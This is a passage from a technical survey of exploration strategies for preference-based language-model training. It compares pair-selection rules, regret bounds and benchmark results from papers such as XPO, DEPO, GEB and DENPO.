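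(a, b) = argmax Var over z of P_z(a ≻ b).

*Double Thompson sampling* looks for responses that might be the best. The learner picks a member at random and takes the candidate with the highest reward under that member, then does the same with another random member. If both picks are the same response, it draws again, and after 30 failed attempts it chooses the second response uniformly at random.

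The rules can choose very different pairs. Suppose two members assign these rewards to four candidates:

| Member | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Their predictions for F against G are 0.95 and 0.05, the widest disagreement of any pair, so the largest-variance rule chooses F and G. But both members agree that D and E are better than F and G. Double Thompson sampling chooses D and E, for which the predictions are 0.73 and 0.27. That comparison gives less information about the rewards as a whole, but it can change which response the learner would give.

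Dwaracherla and colleagues give this as the likely reason double Thompson sampling won in their experiment. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 candidates, the learner chose two, and a simulated judge built on the larger Gemini Pro compared them. The largest-variance rule did very well early on but later fell far behind. Double Thompson sampling matched the performance that passive sampling reached with 30,000 queries, using about a tenth as many. It also beat Boltzmann exploration, which favours candidates with high rewards under a single model without accounting for uncertainty.

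Dwaracherla and colleagues' set-up favoured a rule that concentrates on the best candidates. They never updated the language model, and they measured performance by generating 100 responses and keeping the one with the highest fitted reward. Errors in the fitted rewards of the other 99 responses therefore mattered only if they caused the wrong one to be chosen.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, updated the policy during exploration and found that the best rule depends on who sees the responses. When they measured the quality of the responses shown during training, double Thompson sampling did best and the largest-variance rule worst. When they measured only the trained policy, the largest-variance rule beat double Thompson sampling. A mixture of the two did better still. It takes one member's favourite as the first response and then picks the opponent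 for which the ensemble's prediction varies most:

b = argmax Var over z of P_z(a ≻ b).

This keeps at least one promising response in each comparison and resembles the pairing of a main policy with an exploring policy. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the policy learns less from two responses of similarly high quality, because the gradient of the training loss is smaller.

### Information-directed sampling

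*Information-directed sampling* weighs the expected quality of a response against the information that comparing it would provide. Russo and Van Roy's original version minimises the Bayesian information ratio. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, instead choose the policy that maximises

expected reward + (w/2) × expected information gained,

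where w sets the value of information. The other response in each comparison comes from a fixed baseline policy, as in XPO.

The regret bound follows from a comparison with Thompson sampling. Suppose that Thompson sampling would incur an expected regret g in a round and gain information I, with g²/I at most G. Information-directed sampling maximises the combined objective, so its regret minus w/2 times its information gain is no larger than

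g − (w/2)·I ≤ g²/(2w·I) ≤ G/(2w).

To limit the total information, Qi and colleagues divide the possible environments into K groups of similar ones and make the group the thing to be learned. No sequence of observations can provide more than log K of information about it. Adding up T rounds gives

regret ≤ G·T/(2w) + (w/2)·log K,

which is smallest when w = √(G·T/log K), where it equals √(G·T·log K). For single responses with rewards between 0 and 1, G is at most 4. With a million groups, the average regret after 10,000 rounds is then at most about 0.07. The full theorem adds a small error for treating similar environments as identical and a constant T₀ of unspecified size.

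The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. It also assumes that the learner's posterior distribution concentrates on the true environment as data accumulate, which is part of what exploration is supposed to achieve. The information term includes the numerical rewards, which the judge never reveals. The proof adds up this information over all rounds as if the learner had kept it, although only the responses and verdicts enter the data. The bound may therefore overstate how much the learner can learn from a verdict, which carries at most one bit.

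Computing the information gain over groups of environments is impractical for a language model. Qi and colleagues propose a version that needs less computation. It adds a bonus to each reward based on how much the plausible environments differ from their average, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then optimise the adjusted reward. This version returns to an optimism bonus on individual responses and does not include a rule for choosing pairs.

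### The Google DeepMind experiment

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, three of whom also worked on the 2024 experiment, tested disagreement-based selection on a policy that changes throughout training. They started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on example answers but not with RLHF. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and another 1,000 for the final evaluation, covering subjects including writing, coding, mathematics and summarisation.

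A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulates the judge. It scores both responses, converts the difference in scores into a Bradley–Terry probability, and samples a verdict from that probability. The experiment compares four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Pair sent to the judge | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting policy | Two random draws | Once, after all verdicts |
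| Periodic RLHF | Latest retrained policy | Two random draws | Every 25,600 verdicts, from the initial weights |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | Two of 16 candidates at random | Every 64 verdicts |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | The two of 16 with the largest variance | Every 64 verdicts |

Despite its name, the fourth algorithm has no term for expected reward. It uses the largest-variance rule, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. The experiment did not test double Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show which rule is better here. The largest-variance rule may suit this setting better than the 2024 setting, because the candidates come from an improving policy and bad responses become rarer.

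The selected pairs look sensible. In one example, the task is to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. Among 16 candidates, the pair with the smallest variance consists of two wordings of "positive", while the pair with the largest consists of "positive" and "neutral". Random selection could easily use a verdict on the two equivalent answers.

After each batch, the learner updates the reward model and uses it to train the policy. The training signal for a response is its predicted probability of beating another response, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, because performance collapsed partway through online training without it. They also penalise the policy for moving away from a running average of its recent parameters. Unlike the KL penalty in the regularised game, this penalty does not permanently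 tie the policy to its starting point.

In the main measured result, information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 verdicts to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. At 64 verdicts per batch, 20,000 verdicts allow about 310 updates, while the offline learner trains its policy only after collecting all its verdicts. The tenfold reduction in verdicts therefore combines the effects of online updating and exploration.

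Comparing information-directed exploration with online RLHF nearly isolates the effect of exploration, because both update equally often and train the policy the same way. The exploring version's reward model has a slightly larger output network, but Asghari and colleagues report that this didn't help the other algorithms. In their plot, the exploring version does better at the same number of verdicts. They call the gains from online learning and from exploration both "enormous" but give no number for exploration alone, so the experiment is evidence that choosing informative pairs helps, but not that it gives a tenfold gain.

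### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would need only a million verdicts to match offline RLHF with a billion. To get this figure, they fit a curve to each algorithm's win rate after n verdicts:

win rate = 1 − ½·(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are fitted constants. A larger b means that the win rate approaches 1 faster. If b₁ belongs to the exploring algorithm and b₂ to the offline one, the data saving grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1). Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 verdicts to a thousandfold saving at a million requires b₁ to be about 2.2 times b₂. If the ratio were 1.9, the projected saving would be about 340-fold.

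The projection also assumes that the offline curve holds at a billion verdicts, 5,000 times as many as the experiment collected, and that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison with the starting policy, which would require ever larger reward gaps. If offline RLHF levels off instead, no amount of data would let it catch up. If the exploring algorithm levels off first, the thousandfold saving never appears. The projection is a guess about how two curves continue and shouldn't count as a result.

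Even the tenfold result is hard for outsiders to check. The prompts come from a private collection, and Asghari and colleagues write that they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the work. They developed all four algorithms by trial and error, so differences in tuning could account for part of the gap. The same simulated judge supplies the training feedback and the final evaluation, so a policy that exploited a flaw in that judge would score well on the evaluation prompts too.

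The judge is also unusually convenient for the learner because it follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as does every member of the ensemble, although the judge is much larger. Human verdicts may depend on the pair in ways that no reward score can express, and the experiment does not test whether disagreement is still a good way to choose pairs in that case.

### Informative pairs as training data

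A pair of responses can be very useful for training a reward model but poor for training a policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble to select pairs from the responses of 30 open-weight models. A language model judged each pair, and the researchers used the resulting dataset to train a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. The policy scores below are average gains on four benchmarks, in percentage points, and the reward model is scored on RewardBench 2.

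| Selection rule | Policy | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Reversed double Thompson sampling | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair gave a worse policy than choosing at random. Double Thompson sampling also did worse than random, because it usually selected two strong answers, and the small difference between them gave DPO a weak signal. The reversed version pairs one ensemble member's favourite answer with another's least favourite. Another rule chooses the pair with the highest win probability that the ensemble considers plausible. Both of these rules select answers that differ widely in quality.

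Uncertainty seems to have contributed little to these gains. Melikidze and colleagues did even better on the policy benchmarks (+13.7) without a judge or an ensemble, by always preferring the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. But this method produced a poor reward model, with a gain of only 10.0.

The uncertainty rule in this comparison also has a weakness that the largest-variance rule avoids, because the uncertainty rule measures the uncertainty of each response's reward separately and adds the two. Suppose one member gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 5 and 4. Both predict the same win probability, 0.73. But the separate rewards vary so much that a band of one standard deviation around each gives win probabilities from 0.05 to 0.99. The learner cannot detect a constant added to all rewards for a prompt from comparisons,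 so such differences can persist however many verdicts it collects.

A simpler explanation for the contrast with the Google DeepMind result may be that the two methods use the judged pairs differently. Melikidze and colleagues train the policy directly on the pairs they send to the judge. Asghari and colleagues use the verdicts to improve a reward model, which then scores other pairs for the policy. In their online algorithm, pairs sent to the judge make up only a quarter of the policy's training pairs. The rest combine candidates with high and low predicted rewards, so the policy trains on large quality gaps even when the judged candidates are close in quality. This suggests that disagreement is a better rule for choosing which pairs to send to the judge than for choosing which pairs to train the policy on.

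### Ensembles of pairwise models

All four of these language-model experiments used ensembles of reward scores, so no member could represent a cycle. If the data included no A–C comparisons, the members would all make the same wrong prediction about A against C, as with an ensemble of DPO policies, so the largest-variance rule would not favor that pair. More verdicts on A–B and B–C would only make the members agree more closely.

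Pairwise models can fit the same data and still predict probabilities of 0.94, 0.5 and 0.2 that A beats C. The largest-variance rule would choose that pair whenever both responses were among the candidates. After a few verdicts, the models that predict a win for C would fit the data better than the others, and the next policy would produce C more often.

The change would greatly increase the computation needed for selection if the ensemble members had to process both responses together. The bilinear preference model avoids this because it processes each response separately. Each ensemble member could use its own small network to turn a response's features into a vector, then compute its prediction for any pair with a matrix product, which takes little computation.

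Double Thompson sampling would need a new definition, since a member that represents a cycle may have no favourite response. The learner could instead compute the member's Nash policy over the 16 candidates and draw a response from it. However, if all members had learned the cycle correctly, two such draws would keep producing comparisons among A, B and C, even though the learner had nothing left to learn from them. Liu and colleagues' mixed rule adapts better. It would draw the first response from the Nash policy, then choose the candidate whose predicted preference against that response varies most across members. This is essentially BENPO's rule, but with an ensemble and a few sampled candidates, so BENPO's guarantee would not carry over.

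Liu and colleagues came closest to testing such a setting when they replaced their reward-based judge with GPT-4o-mini, whose verdicts need not follow any score. The learning curves became noisier. One method that chooses pairs by the reward gaps implied by DPO learned quickly at first, but passive online sampling eventually overtook it. It is unclear whether cycles were responsible, because the new judge also added randomness, and Liu and colleagues' own learner still used an ensemble of reward scores. A more direct test would compare a reward ensemble with a pairwise ensemble, using the same number of verdicts for each, on the cyclic UltraFeedback datasets built to test the bilinear model.

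## Whether regularisation removes the need to explore

Wu and colleagues prove that a regularised learner can achieve logarithmic regret without accounting for uncertainty. Nan and colleagues prove that a regularised learner that samples only from its current policy may learn nothing for an exponentially long time. These results are compatible because regret can grow slowly with the number of rounds while its constant grows very rapidly as the KL weight β shrinks. Comparing the methods fairly therefore requires fixing β and counting preference comparisons instead of rounds.

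### Guarantees per comparison

The table converts each guarantee into a dual gap (or reward shortfall) after n comparisons. The growth columns omit all constants, including the eluder coefficient, the size of the model class, and β, which has its own column.

| Method | Regret over T rounds | Dependence on β | Comparisons per round | Gap after n comparisons | Computation in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
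| Greedy sampling | log T | exp(1/β) | 1 | log n / n | Model fit, game solution |
| Greedy sampling with a coverage policy | (log T)² or √T | 1/β or none | 1 | (log n)²/n or 1/√n | Model fit, game solution |
| BENPO | log T | 1/β | 1 | log n / n | Model fit, game solution, search over responses |
| Most uncertain opponent, in batches | One good policy in about 2d rounds | None | Set by the target gap | 1/√n | Model fit, game solution, search over policies |
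| ENPO | √T | About 1/β² | t²(t + 1) in round t | n^(−1/8) | Policy update, search over two policies |
| XPO (rewards only) | √T | No exponential factor | 1 | 1/√n | Policy update with a non-convex loss |
| Recalibrated optimism (rewards only) | T^((β+1)/(β+2)) | In the exponent | 1 | n^(−1/(β+2)) | Reward fit with a bonus |
| INPO | No bound proved | At least exponential in 1/β in the worst case | Fixed batch | Can stay constant for about exp(1/(4β)) pairs | Policy update |

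Ye and colleagues proposed the batch method, and Li and Yan proposed recalibrated optimism. The bounds for the batch method and ENPO apply only to the best policy found, which for ENPO may be a mixture.

ENPO and XPO look equally good when judged by number of rounds, but a million comparisons are enough for a million rounds of XPO and only about 44 rounds of ENPO. Nan and colleagues point out that XPO avoids large batches only when its second response always comes from the same policy, which lets it reuse all its old data. A preference game requires a changing sampler, and XPO then needs growing batches too, with t samples in round t.

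The ranking of the other general-preference methods depends on β. With a million comparisons and every constant except β set to one, the bounds on the gap at β = 1 are about 0.00001 for BENPO, 0.00004 for greedy sampling and 0.001 for the batch method. At β = 0.1, they are 0.00014 for BENPO, 0.30 for greedy sampling and still 0.001 for the batch method. At β = 0.0025, the batch method has the lowest bound, BENPO's is 0.0055, and greedy sampling's exceeds 10¹⁶⁸.

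How soon a logarithmic bound falls below √T therefore depends heavily on its constant. With a constant of exp(1/β), this takes about 3,700 rounds at β = 0.5, about 3.4 × 10¹¹ at β = 0.1, and about 5 × 10²⁰ at β = 0.05. These figures use the exponent that Wu and colleagues state in their theorem, and the larger exponent in their proof would increase them greatly. BENPO's bound has a factor of 1/β instead, so at β = 0.1 it falls below √T after only about 8,000 rounds.

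### A game in which passive sampling learns nothing

Nan and colleagues' lower bound uses one prompt and three responses. Response a always beats b, b always beats c, and a and c tie. No reward score fits these preferences, because any score that ranks a above b and b above c also ranks a above c. The reference policy produces responses a and c with probability ε = exp(−1/(4β)) each, and b otherwise. The construction requires β below about 0.09.

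INPO starts from the reference policy and samples passively, so nearly all of its pairs compare b with itself. The loss on such a pair is the same for every policy, so the policy has no reason to change and the next batch is just as uninformative. A round of n pairs contains a or c with probability at most 4nε. With probability at least 1 − δ, INPO sees neither response in any round as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ·exp(1/(4β)).

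For δ = 0.05, this covers about 900 million pairs at β = 0.01 and about 3,350 at β = 0.02, but only one at β = 0.05. Like the result for online DPO, the bound matters only when the penalty is weak.

Until INPO samples a or c, its policy is easy to beat. A rival policy that always gives a wins almost every comparison and incurs a penalty of β·log(1/ε), which is exactly 1/4, so it scores about 0.75. The reference policy therefore has a dual gap of about 0.25 however small β is. Nan and colleagues use a weaker bound in their proof, β·KL(π₀‖π*), where π* is the Nash policy. They call it a constant because it doesn't change between rounds, but it shrinks with β and is only about 0.04 at β = 0.01. The Nash policy at that β gives a about 78% of the time, c 21% and b 1%.

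INPO fails because it never collects the comparisons that would identify the first mirror-descent step. Its policy class is large enough, since Nan and colleagues include the reference policy, the Nash policy and enough exact mirror-descent steps to get from one to the other.

Greedy sampling can fail on the same game without violating its logarithmic regret bound. Suppose the first fitted model rates every pair as even. The main policy then equals the reference policy, and the learner waits at least 1/(4ε) rounds on average for a pair that contains a or c. With a gap of 0.25 per round, its regret over that wait is about exp(1/(4β))/16, or 4.5 billion at β = 0.01. The greedy bound contains exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ at that β, so this loss is well within the bound.

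Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs an exponential factor. By this calculation, it does on this game, unless the learner starts with a fitted model that favours a. BENPO avoids the wait because the candidate preference functions differ on b against a and on b against c, so it queries one of those pairs as soon as the main policy gives b.

### The cost of a rare response

The same problem arises with ordinary rewards. Let β be 0.1, and suppose response C has a reward of 1 and every other response has a reward of 0. If the reference policy gives C with probability 0.0001, the odds of C in the best regularised policy are

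0.0001 × e¹⁰ : 0.9999 ≈ 2.2 : 1,

so the policy should give C about 69% of the time. But samples from the reference policy contain C only once in 10,000 draws. A greedy learner that starts with no information draws two responses per round and waits about 5,000 rounds on average to see C. It loses 0.116 in regularised reward per round, or about 580 in total, while √T after 5,000 rounds is only 71.

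Doubling β to 0.2 nearly removes the problem. The best policy then gives C only 1.5% of the time, and a learner that never finds C loses about 0.003 per round. A strong enough penalty therefore makes the search unnecessary, because even the best policy rarely gives C. A developer who wants the model to change a lot can't rely on such a penalty to replace exploration.

Deliberate exploration is not always faster. If A and C are the only responses, an exploring policy can compare them in the first round. But if the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 responses, and a verdict on one gives no information about the others, the exploring policy has to try them one at a time. It reaches C after about 5,000 comparisons on average, no sooner than the greedy learner. Exploring reduces the number of comparisons needed only if the eluder coefficient is small, so that a few comparisons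 rule out many responses.

Other theorems give bounds that depend explicitly on how rare good responses are. Lee and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling contains 1/c, where c measures how well the coverage policy represents every feature direction. If A and C have features at right angles and the reference policy serves as the coverage policy, c is 0.0001 and 1/c is 10,000. Nan and colleagues write that this bound also depends exponentially on 1/β, but the bound is stated as linear in 1/β because Lee and colleagues assume good coverage from the start. According to Nan and colleagues, a 2025 method by Nayak and colleagues also achieves logarithmic regret without an exponential factor, but only for linear models.

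Li and Yan use a number κ to describe the mismatch between the reference policy and the judge. They assume that whenever the judge strongly prefers one response to another, the reference policy gives the preferred one at least 1/κ times as often as the other. If the rewards are large enough, always comparing with the reference policy can delay learning for about κ rounds. The regret of their own method contains only a factor of κ^β, which is about 2.5 for κ = 10,000 and β = 0.1.

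They also conjecture that a learner can remove every exponential factor only by accepting regret that grows faster with T, at a rate set by β. BENPO's logarithmic bound doesn't refute this, because the conjecture is for a setting that allows rewards with a large range, whereas the payoffs in a preference game are win rates between 0 and 1.

### How often starting models give good responses

The best practical argument against the pessimistic theorems is that INPO clearly improved its starting model at β = 0.0025 in Nan and colleagues' own experiments. At that weight, exp(1/(4β)) is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, so no feasible amount of sampling would have produced an improvement if real prompts resembled the three-response game. Small weights are not unusual. Li and Yan report that the best values for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, were around 0.01 and 0.02, although its rewards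 were not confined to the range from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain this success, because β = 0.0025 allows the best policy to give a response e⁴⁰⁰ times as often as the reference policy does. More likely, the starting model already gives fairly good responses often enough for ordinary sampling to find them. The single training pass per stage probably also kept the policy much closer to its starting point than the nominal β requires.

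INPO's improvement doesn't show that exploration is unnecessary, because a learner can improve on the responses it samples while missing much better ones. How much it misses depends on whether rare behaviours carry over between prompts. INPO sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, or 480,000 in all. A useful way of answering that appears once in 10,000 responses on every kind of prompt would turn up about 48 times, and the policy could learn to use it everywhere. An equally rare solution that works for only one prompt would have a 0.08% chance of appearing among that prompt's eight responses.

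*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how the starting model affects exploration. Its theory covers a simplified class of language models that the learner can access only by sampling, and rewards instead of general preferences. It proves that a learner can use feedback efficiently even if the starting model rarely gives near-optimal responses, but that poor coverage sets a minimum running time for any algorithm in its framework. In the example with C, a good explorer might need only a few verdicts, but if it relies on ordinary samples, it still has to generate about 10,000 responses to obtain one C. Exploration can therefore replace verdicts with computation, which is more worthwhile when people do the judging than when a cheap model does.

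Tasks with checkable answers give the clearest measurements of coverage. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open coding model, repeatedly attempt a set of real software issues. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with a single attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts, so on many issues it could produce a correct solution but usually didn't. On most of the remaining 44%, its chance of success per attempt was probably below about 1%. The model is now old, but the result shows how widely coverage can vary between prompts, which an average would hide.

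Coverage is harder to measure for open-ended answers, which have no test for whether a response is good. Probability ratios such as Ye and colleagues' exp(25) are calculated for exact texts, but the starting model may often give equally good answers in different words.

### A measurement that could settle the question

Benchmark scores can't settle the dispute, because their fixed opponents may not include the worst-case rival. A better test would train a policy with passive or greedy sampling until it stops improving, then train a rival specifically to beat it, using many more preference judgments and help from other models and human-written answers. Both policies would be subject to the same KL penalty, so the rival's score would give a lower bound on the dual gap. If even this larger search found no rival with a clear advantage, additional exploration would probably have helped little.

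If a rival did win, the researchers would need to check whether the starting model could have produced the rival's responses. They could sample 10,000 responses per prompt from the starting model and have the judge count those that do as well against the trained policy as the rival's do. Counting equally successful responses, instead of identical texts, avoids the problem with exp(25). For 300 prompts, this takes at least three million verdicts, so the judge would have to be a language model.

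If 1% of the starting model's responses match the rival's, eight draws would include at least one match on about 8% of prompts, or 1,600 prompts in a batch of 20,000. Ordinary sampling would then find such responses often, so the failure would more likely come from noisy verdicts or the training update. If none of the 10,000 responses to a prompt matched, the probability of a matching response to that prompt would be below about 0.0003, with 95% confidence. If this happened on many prompts, poor coverage would be the likely cause. The researchers could confirm this by repeating the training with an exploring policy and the same number of verdicts, then checking whether the rival's advantage shrinks.

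## What language-model experiments show about exploration

A learner that keeps collecting comparisons from its latest policy usually beats one with a fixed dataset, whether or not it explores deliberately. So to measure what exploration adds, researchers have to compare it with passive sampling that uses the same number of rounds, responses and verdicts. The Google DeepMind experiment came close to this but produced no number for exploration alone. Most other experiments report scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the policy's responses to 805 prompts with those of a GPT-4 model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the policy wins, usually corrected for response length.

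### Online training against offline training

In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested their method on Zephyr-7B, an open model already fine-tuned on example conversations, with 60,000 training prompts from UltraFeedback. The baselines, offline DPO and offline IPO, trained once on two random responses per prompt. The online learner ran three rounds of self-play IPO, using the winner of a four-response tournament as the exploring policy's response. It beat the offline IPO policy in 78% of comparisons on held-out prompts. It scored 17.67% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.36% for offline IPO and 4.63% for the starting model.

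These results are good evidence for the whole online procedure but not for exploration, because every baseline was offline. Besides exploring, the online learner had fresh responses from improved policies, a preference model retrained in each round, and three extra comparisons per prompt from the tournament. Three online rounds with two ordinary samples per prompt would have been a suitable control. The 78% figure is also weakened because the preference model that labelled the training data judged the final comparisons. However, the improvement also appeared on AlpacaEval 2, which used GPT-4 as the judge.

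Xie and colleagues ran the missing kind of control by comparing XPO with iterative DPO, which is the same training procedure without the optimism bonus. Both methods ran for three rounds on 20,000 prompts each, starting from a Llama-3-8B model that Dong and colleagues had fine-tuned on example answers. The starting model scored 9.1 on AlpacaEval 2. One round of DPO raised this to 23.3 and two more raised it to 27.3, while three rounds of XPO reached 29.4. The first round trains on responses from the starting model, so it is effectively offline. By this rough division, offline training added 14.2 points, later rounds added 4.1 and the bonus added 2.0. The later rounds also used new prompts, so not all of the 4.1 points came from fresher responses.

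On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, the corresponding gains were 9.8, 5.7 and 2.3 points. XPO also scored 76.0 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, while DPO fell slightly below the starting model's 73.5. But Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points. A two-point difference between single runs could easily be noise. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, researchers need about nine runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points.

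### What an optimism bonus adds to online DPO

Two other groups tested optimism bonuses on the same starting model, also with three rounds. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores. POPO is the inner loop of SE-POPO, and its scores come from the DEPO experiments.

| Method and experiment | Starting model | Online DPO | With bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Xie and colleagues | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 | +2.0 |
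| XPO, Zhang and colleagues | 10.2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | +2.1 |
| POPO, Zhang and colleagues | 10.2 | 36.1 | 40.1 | +4.0 |
| DEPO, Zhang and colleagues | 10.2 | 36.1 | 41.6 | +5.4 |
| Best GEB variant, Li and colleagues | not given | 25.7 | 28.3 | +2.6 |
| Weakest GEB variant, Li and colleagues | not given | 25.7 | 24.9 | −0.8 |

The three scores for online DPO differ by more than ten points, about twice the largest gain from any bonus. The groups used different preference models to label the data, and the DEPO paper doesn't say whether its AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. These choices evidently matter more than the bonus, so only comparisons within one experiment are informative. XPO gained about two points in each of two experiments, which is mild evidence that its bonus helps.

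Li and colleagues give the best information on variation between runs. They trained the Llama model and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and measured how often each trained policy beat its own starting model on held-out prompts. With a KL penalty, online DPO won 77.5% of the time with Mistral, averaged over five runs, while the three GEB variants won 79.6% to 80.6%. With Llama, online DPO won 72.9% and the GEB variants won 73.9% to 74.6%. Standard deviations were between 0.9 and 1.3 points.

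Li and colleagues also compared GEB with DPO using two other divergences, for a total of 18 comparisons between a GEB variant and DPO. GEB had the higher average win rate in all 18, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, and 13 of the differences were significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests. The three variants share a baseline in each setting, so the 18 results are not independent. GEB also had a tuning advantage, because they chose the best of several bonus strengths and DPO has no equivalent parameter. Repeating the chosen settings with new seeds should remove most of this selection effect, so a real gain of one to three points seems likely in this set-up.

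For the older bonuses, the same paper gives only single-run win rates, and none clearly beats DPO on both models.

| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report larger gains for DEPO on AlpacaEval 2 than on the two tests judged by the training preference model. In those two tests, DEPO beat the starting model 74.1% of the time on held-out training-style prompts, against 72.5% for DPO, and 92.8% of the time on AlpacaEval prompts, against 91.2%. All methods used the same base model, judge and way of drawing pairs, so the comparison isolates the change in the loss well. The scores have margins of about half a point, but the main text doesn't define them or give the number of runs.

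One of the paper's ablations suggests that the real variation is larger than the stated margins of about 0.3. When Zhang and colleagues cut the bonus weight to a tenth of its usual value, the average reward on the training-style prompts was −3.89, compared with −1.94 at the usual weight and −2.36 for DPO without a bonus. A bonus that weak should give nearly the same result as DPO, but the reward was lower by several times the stated margins. Doubling the usual weight also gave a lower reward than DPO. Either DEPO works only within a narrow range of bonus weights, or runs vary more than the margins imply.

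None of these comparisons tests the theory's main prediction, that passive sampling should fail most badly when the KL weight β is small. Zhang and colleagues varied β from 0.1 to 0.01 for DEPO, and its win rate on AlpacaEval prompts stayed between 92.1% and 92.8%. They did not run DPO at each value, so it is unclear whether the gain from exploration grows as β falls.

### Whether the bonus improves the data

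An exploration bonus can raise scores without any exploration, because it also changes the loss on responses the learner already has. The timing of the gains helps separate the two effects. In the usual three-round procedure, training with and without the bonus starts on responses from the same model, so a difference at the end of round one cannot come from better data, and exploration can help only from round two.

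XPO's results fit this pattern. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, XPO was 1.1 points behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after the first round, 1.0 ahead after the second and 2.0 ahead after the third. DEPO's results are mixed. On the training-style prompts, it led DPO by 0.2 points after the first round, 2.3 after the second and 1.6 after the third. On AlpacaEval prompts, it already led by 2.1 points after the first round and led by 1.6 after the third, so its advantage there probably came from the altered loss.

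A more direct test would swap the datasets. Researchers could train one policy with plain DPO on the comparisons that an exploring learner collected, and another with the bonus on passively collected comparisons. If exploration causes the gain, the policy trained on the explorer's data should do better.

There is some direct evidence that exploration changes the data collected. Zhang and colleagues measured how widely the collected pairs spread across the 512 feature directions that DEPO uses to calculate its bonus. The ten most heavily used directions accounted for 69% of the variation with DPO, 62% with XPO and POPO, and 59% with DEPO, so the exploration methods collected more varied pairs, at least in that feature space. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the coherence of GEB's responses and found no consistent loss from its shift towards rarer ones.

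The largest gains from exploration come on tasks where good answers are rare. Li and colleagues started with about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, could solve within two attempts, which left about 12,000. They trained the model on these with DPO or GEB, using a program to check the answers. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the DPO policy solved 57.8% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, while the GEB policies solved 64.6% to 65.8%. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the DPO policy scored 23.2% and the GEB policies scored 28.2% to 29.5%. That exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is less than two problems.

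Exploration should matter on this kind of task, and the program rules out a judge's bias. But measuring success in 16 attempts also rewards a policy for giving varied answers. DPO may have made the model concentrate on fewer approaches, and GEB's bonus may have prevented this without finding any new solutions. The starting model's score would help show whether GEB found new solutions or only preserved variety, but the results table doesn't include it. Comparing how many training problems each method solved for the first time would help more.

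DEPO's code experiment also avoids a judge model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming problems, preferring whichever of two programs passed more tests. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy held-out problems on the first attempt, compared with 57.6% for DPO, and 18.8% of medium problems, compared with 14.5%. On hard problems, the scores were 9.7% and 8.7%. One might expect the largest gain on hard problems if the bonus helped mainly by finding rare solutions, but even a good explorer may learn slowly there, because comparing two programs that pass no tests gives little information about how to solve the problem.

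### Larger steps or better exploration

Nan and colleagues tested the practical version of their adversarial method, DENPO, against the passive method INPO. They used each method to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds on 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round, with three runs at each of four step sizes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o-mini, and on Arena-Hard. Before training, the model scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.4 on Arena-Hard.

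| Step size η | KL weight β | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 1.3 | 50.8 ± 1.9 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 52.1 ± 2.6 | 52.6 ± 3.1 | 48.6 ± 2.0 | 53.1 ± 2.2 |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 46.3 ± 2.9 | 57.6 ± 2.9 | 38.7 ± 2.4 | 51.4 ± 3.0 |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 30.2 ± 2.4 | 58.3 ± 1.0 | 17.7 ± 5.4 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

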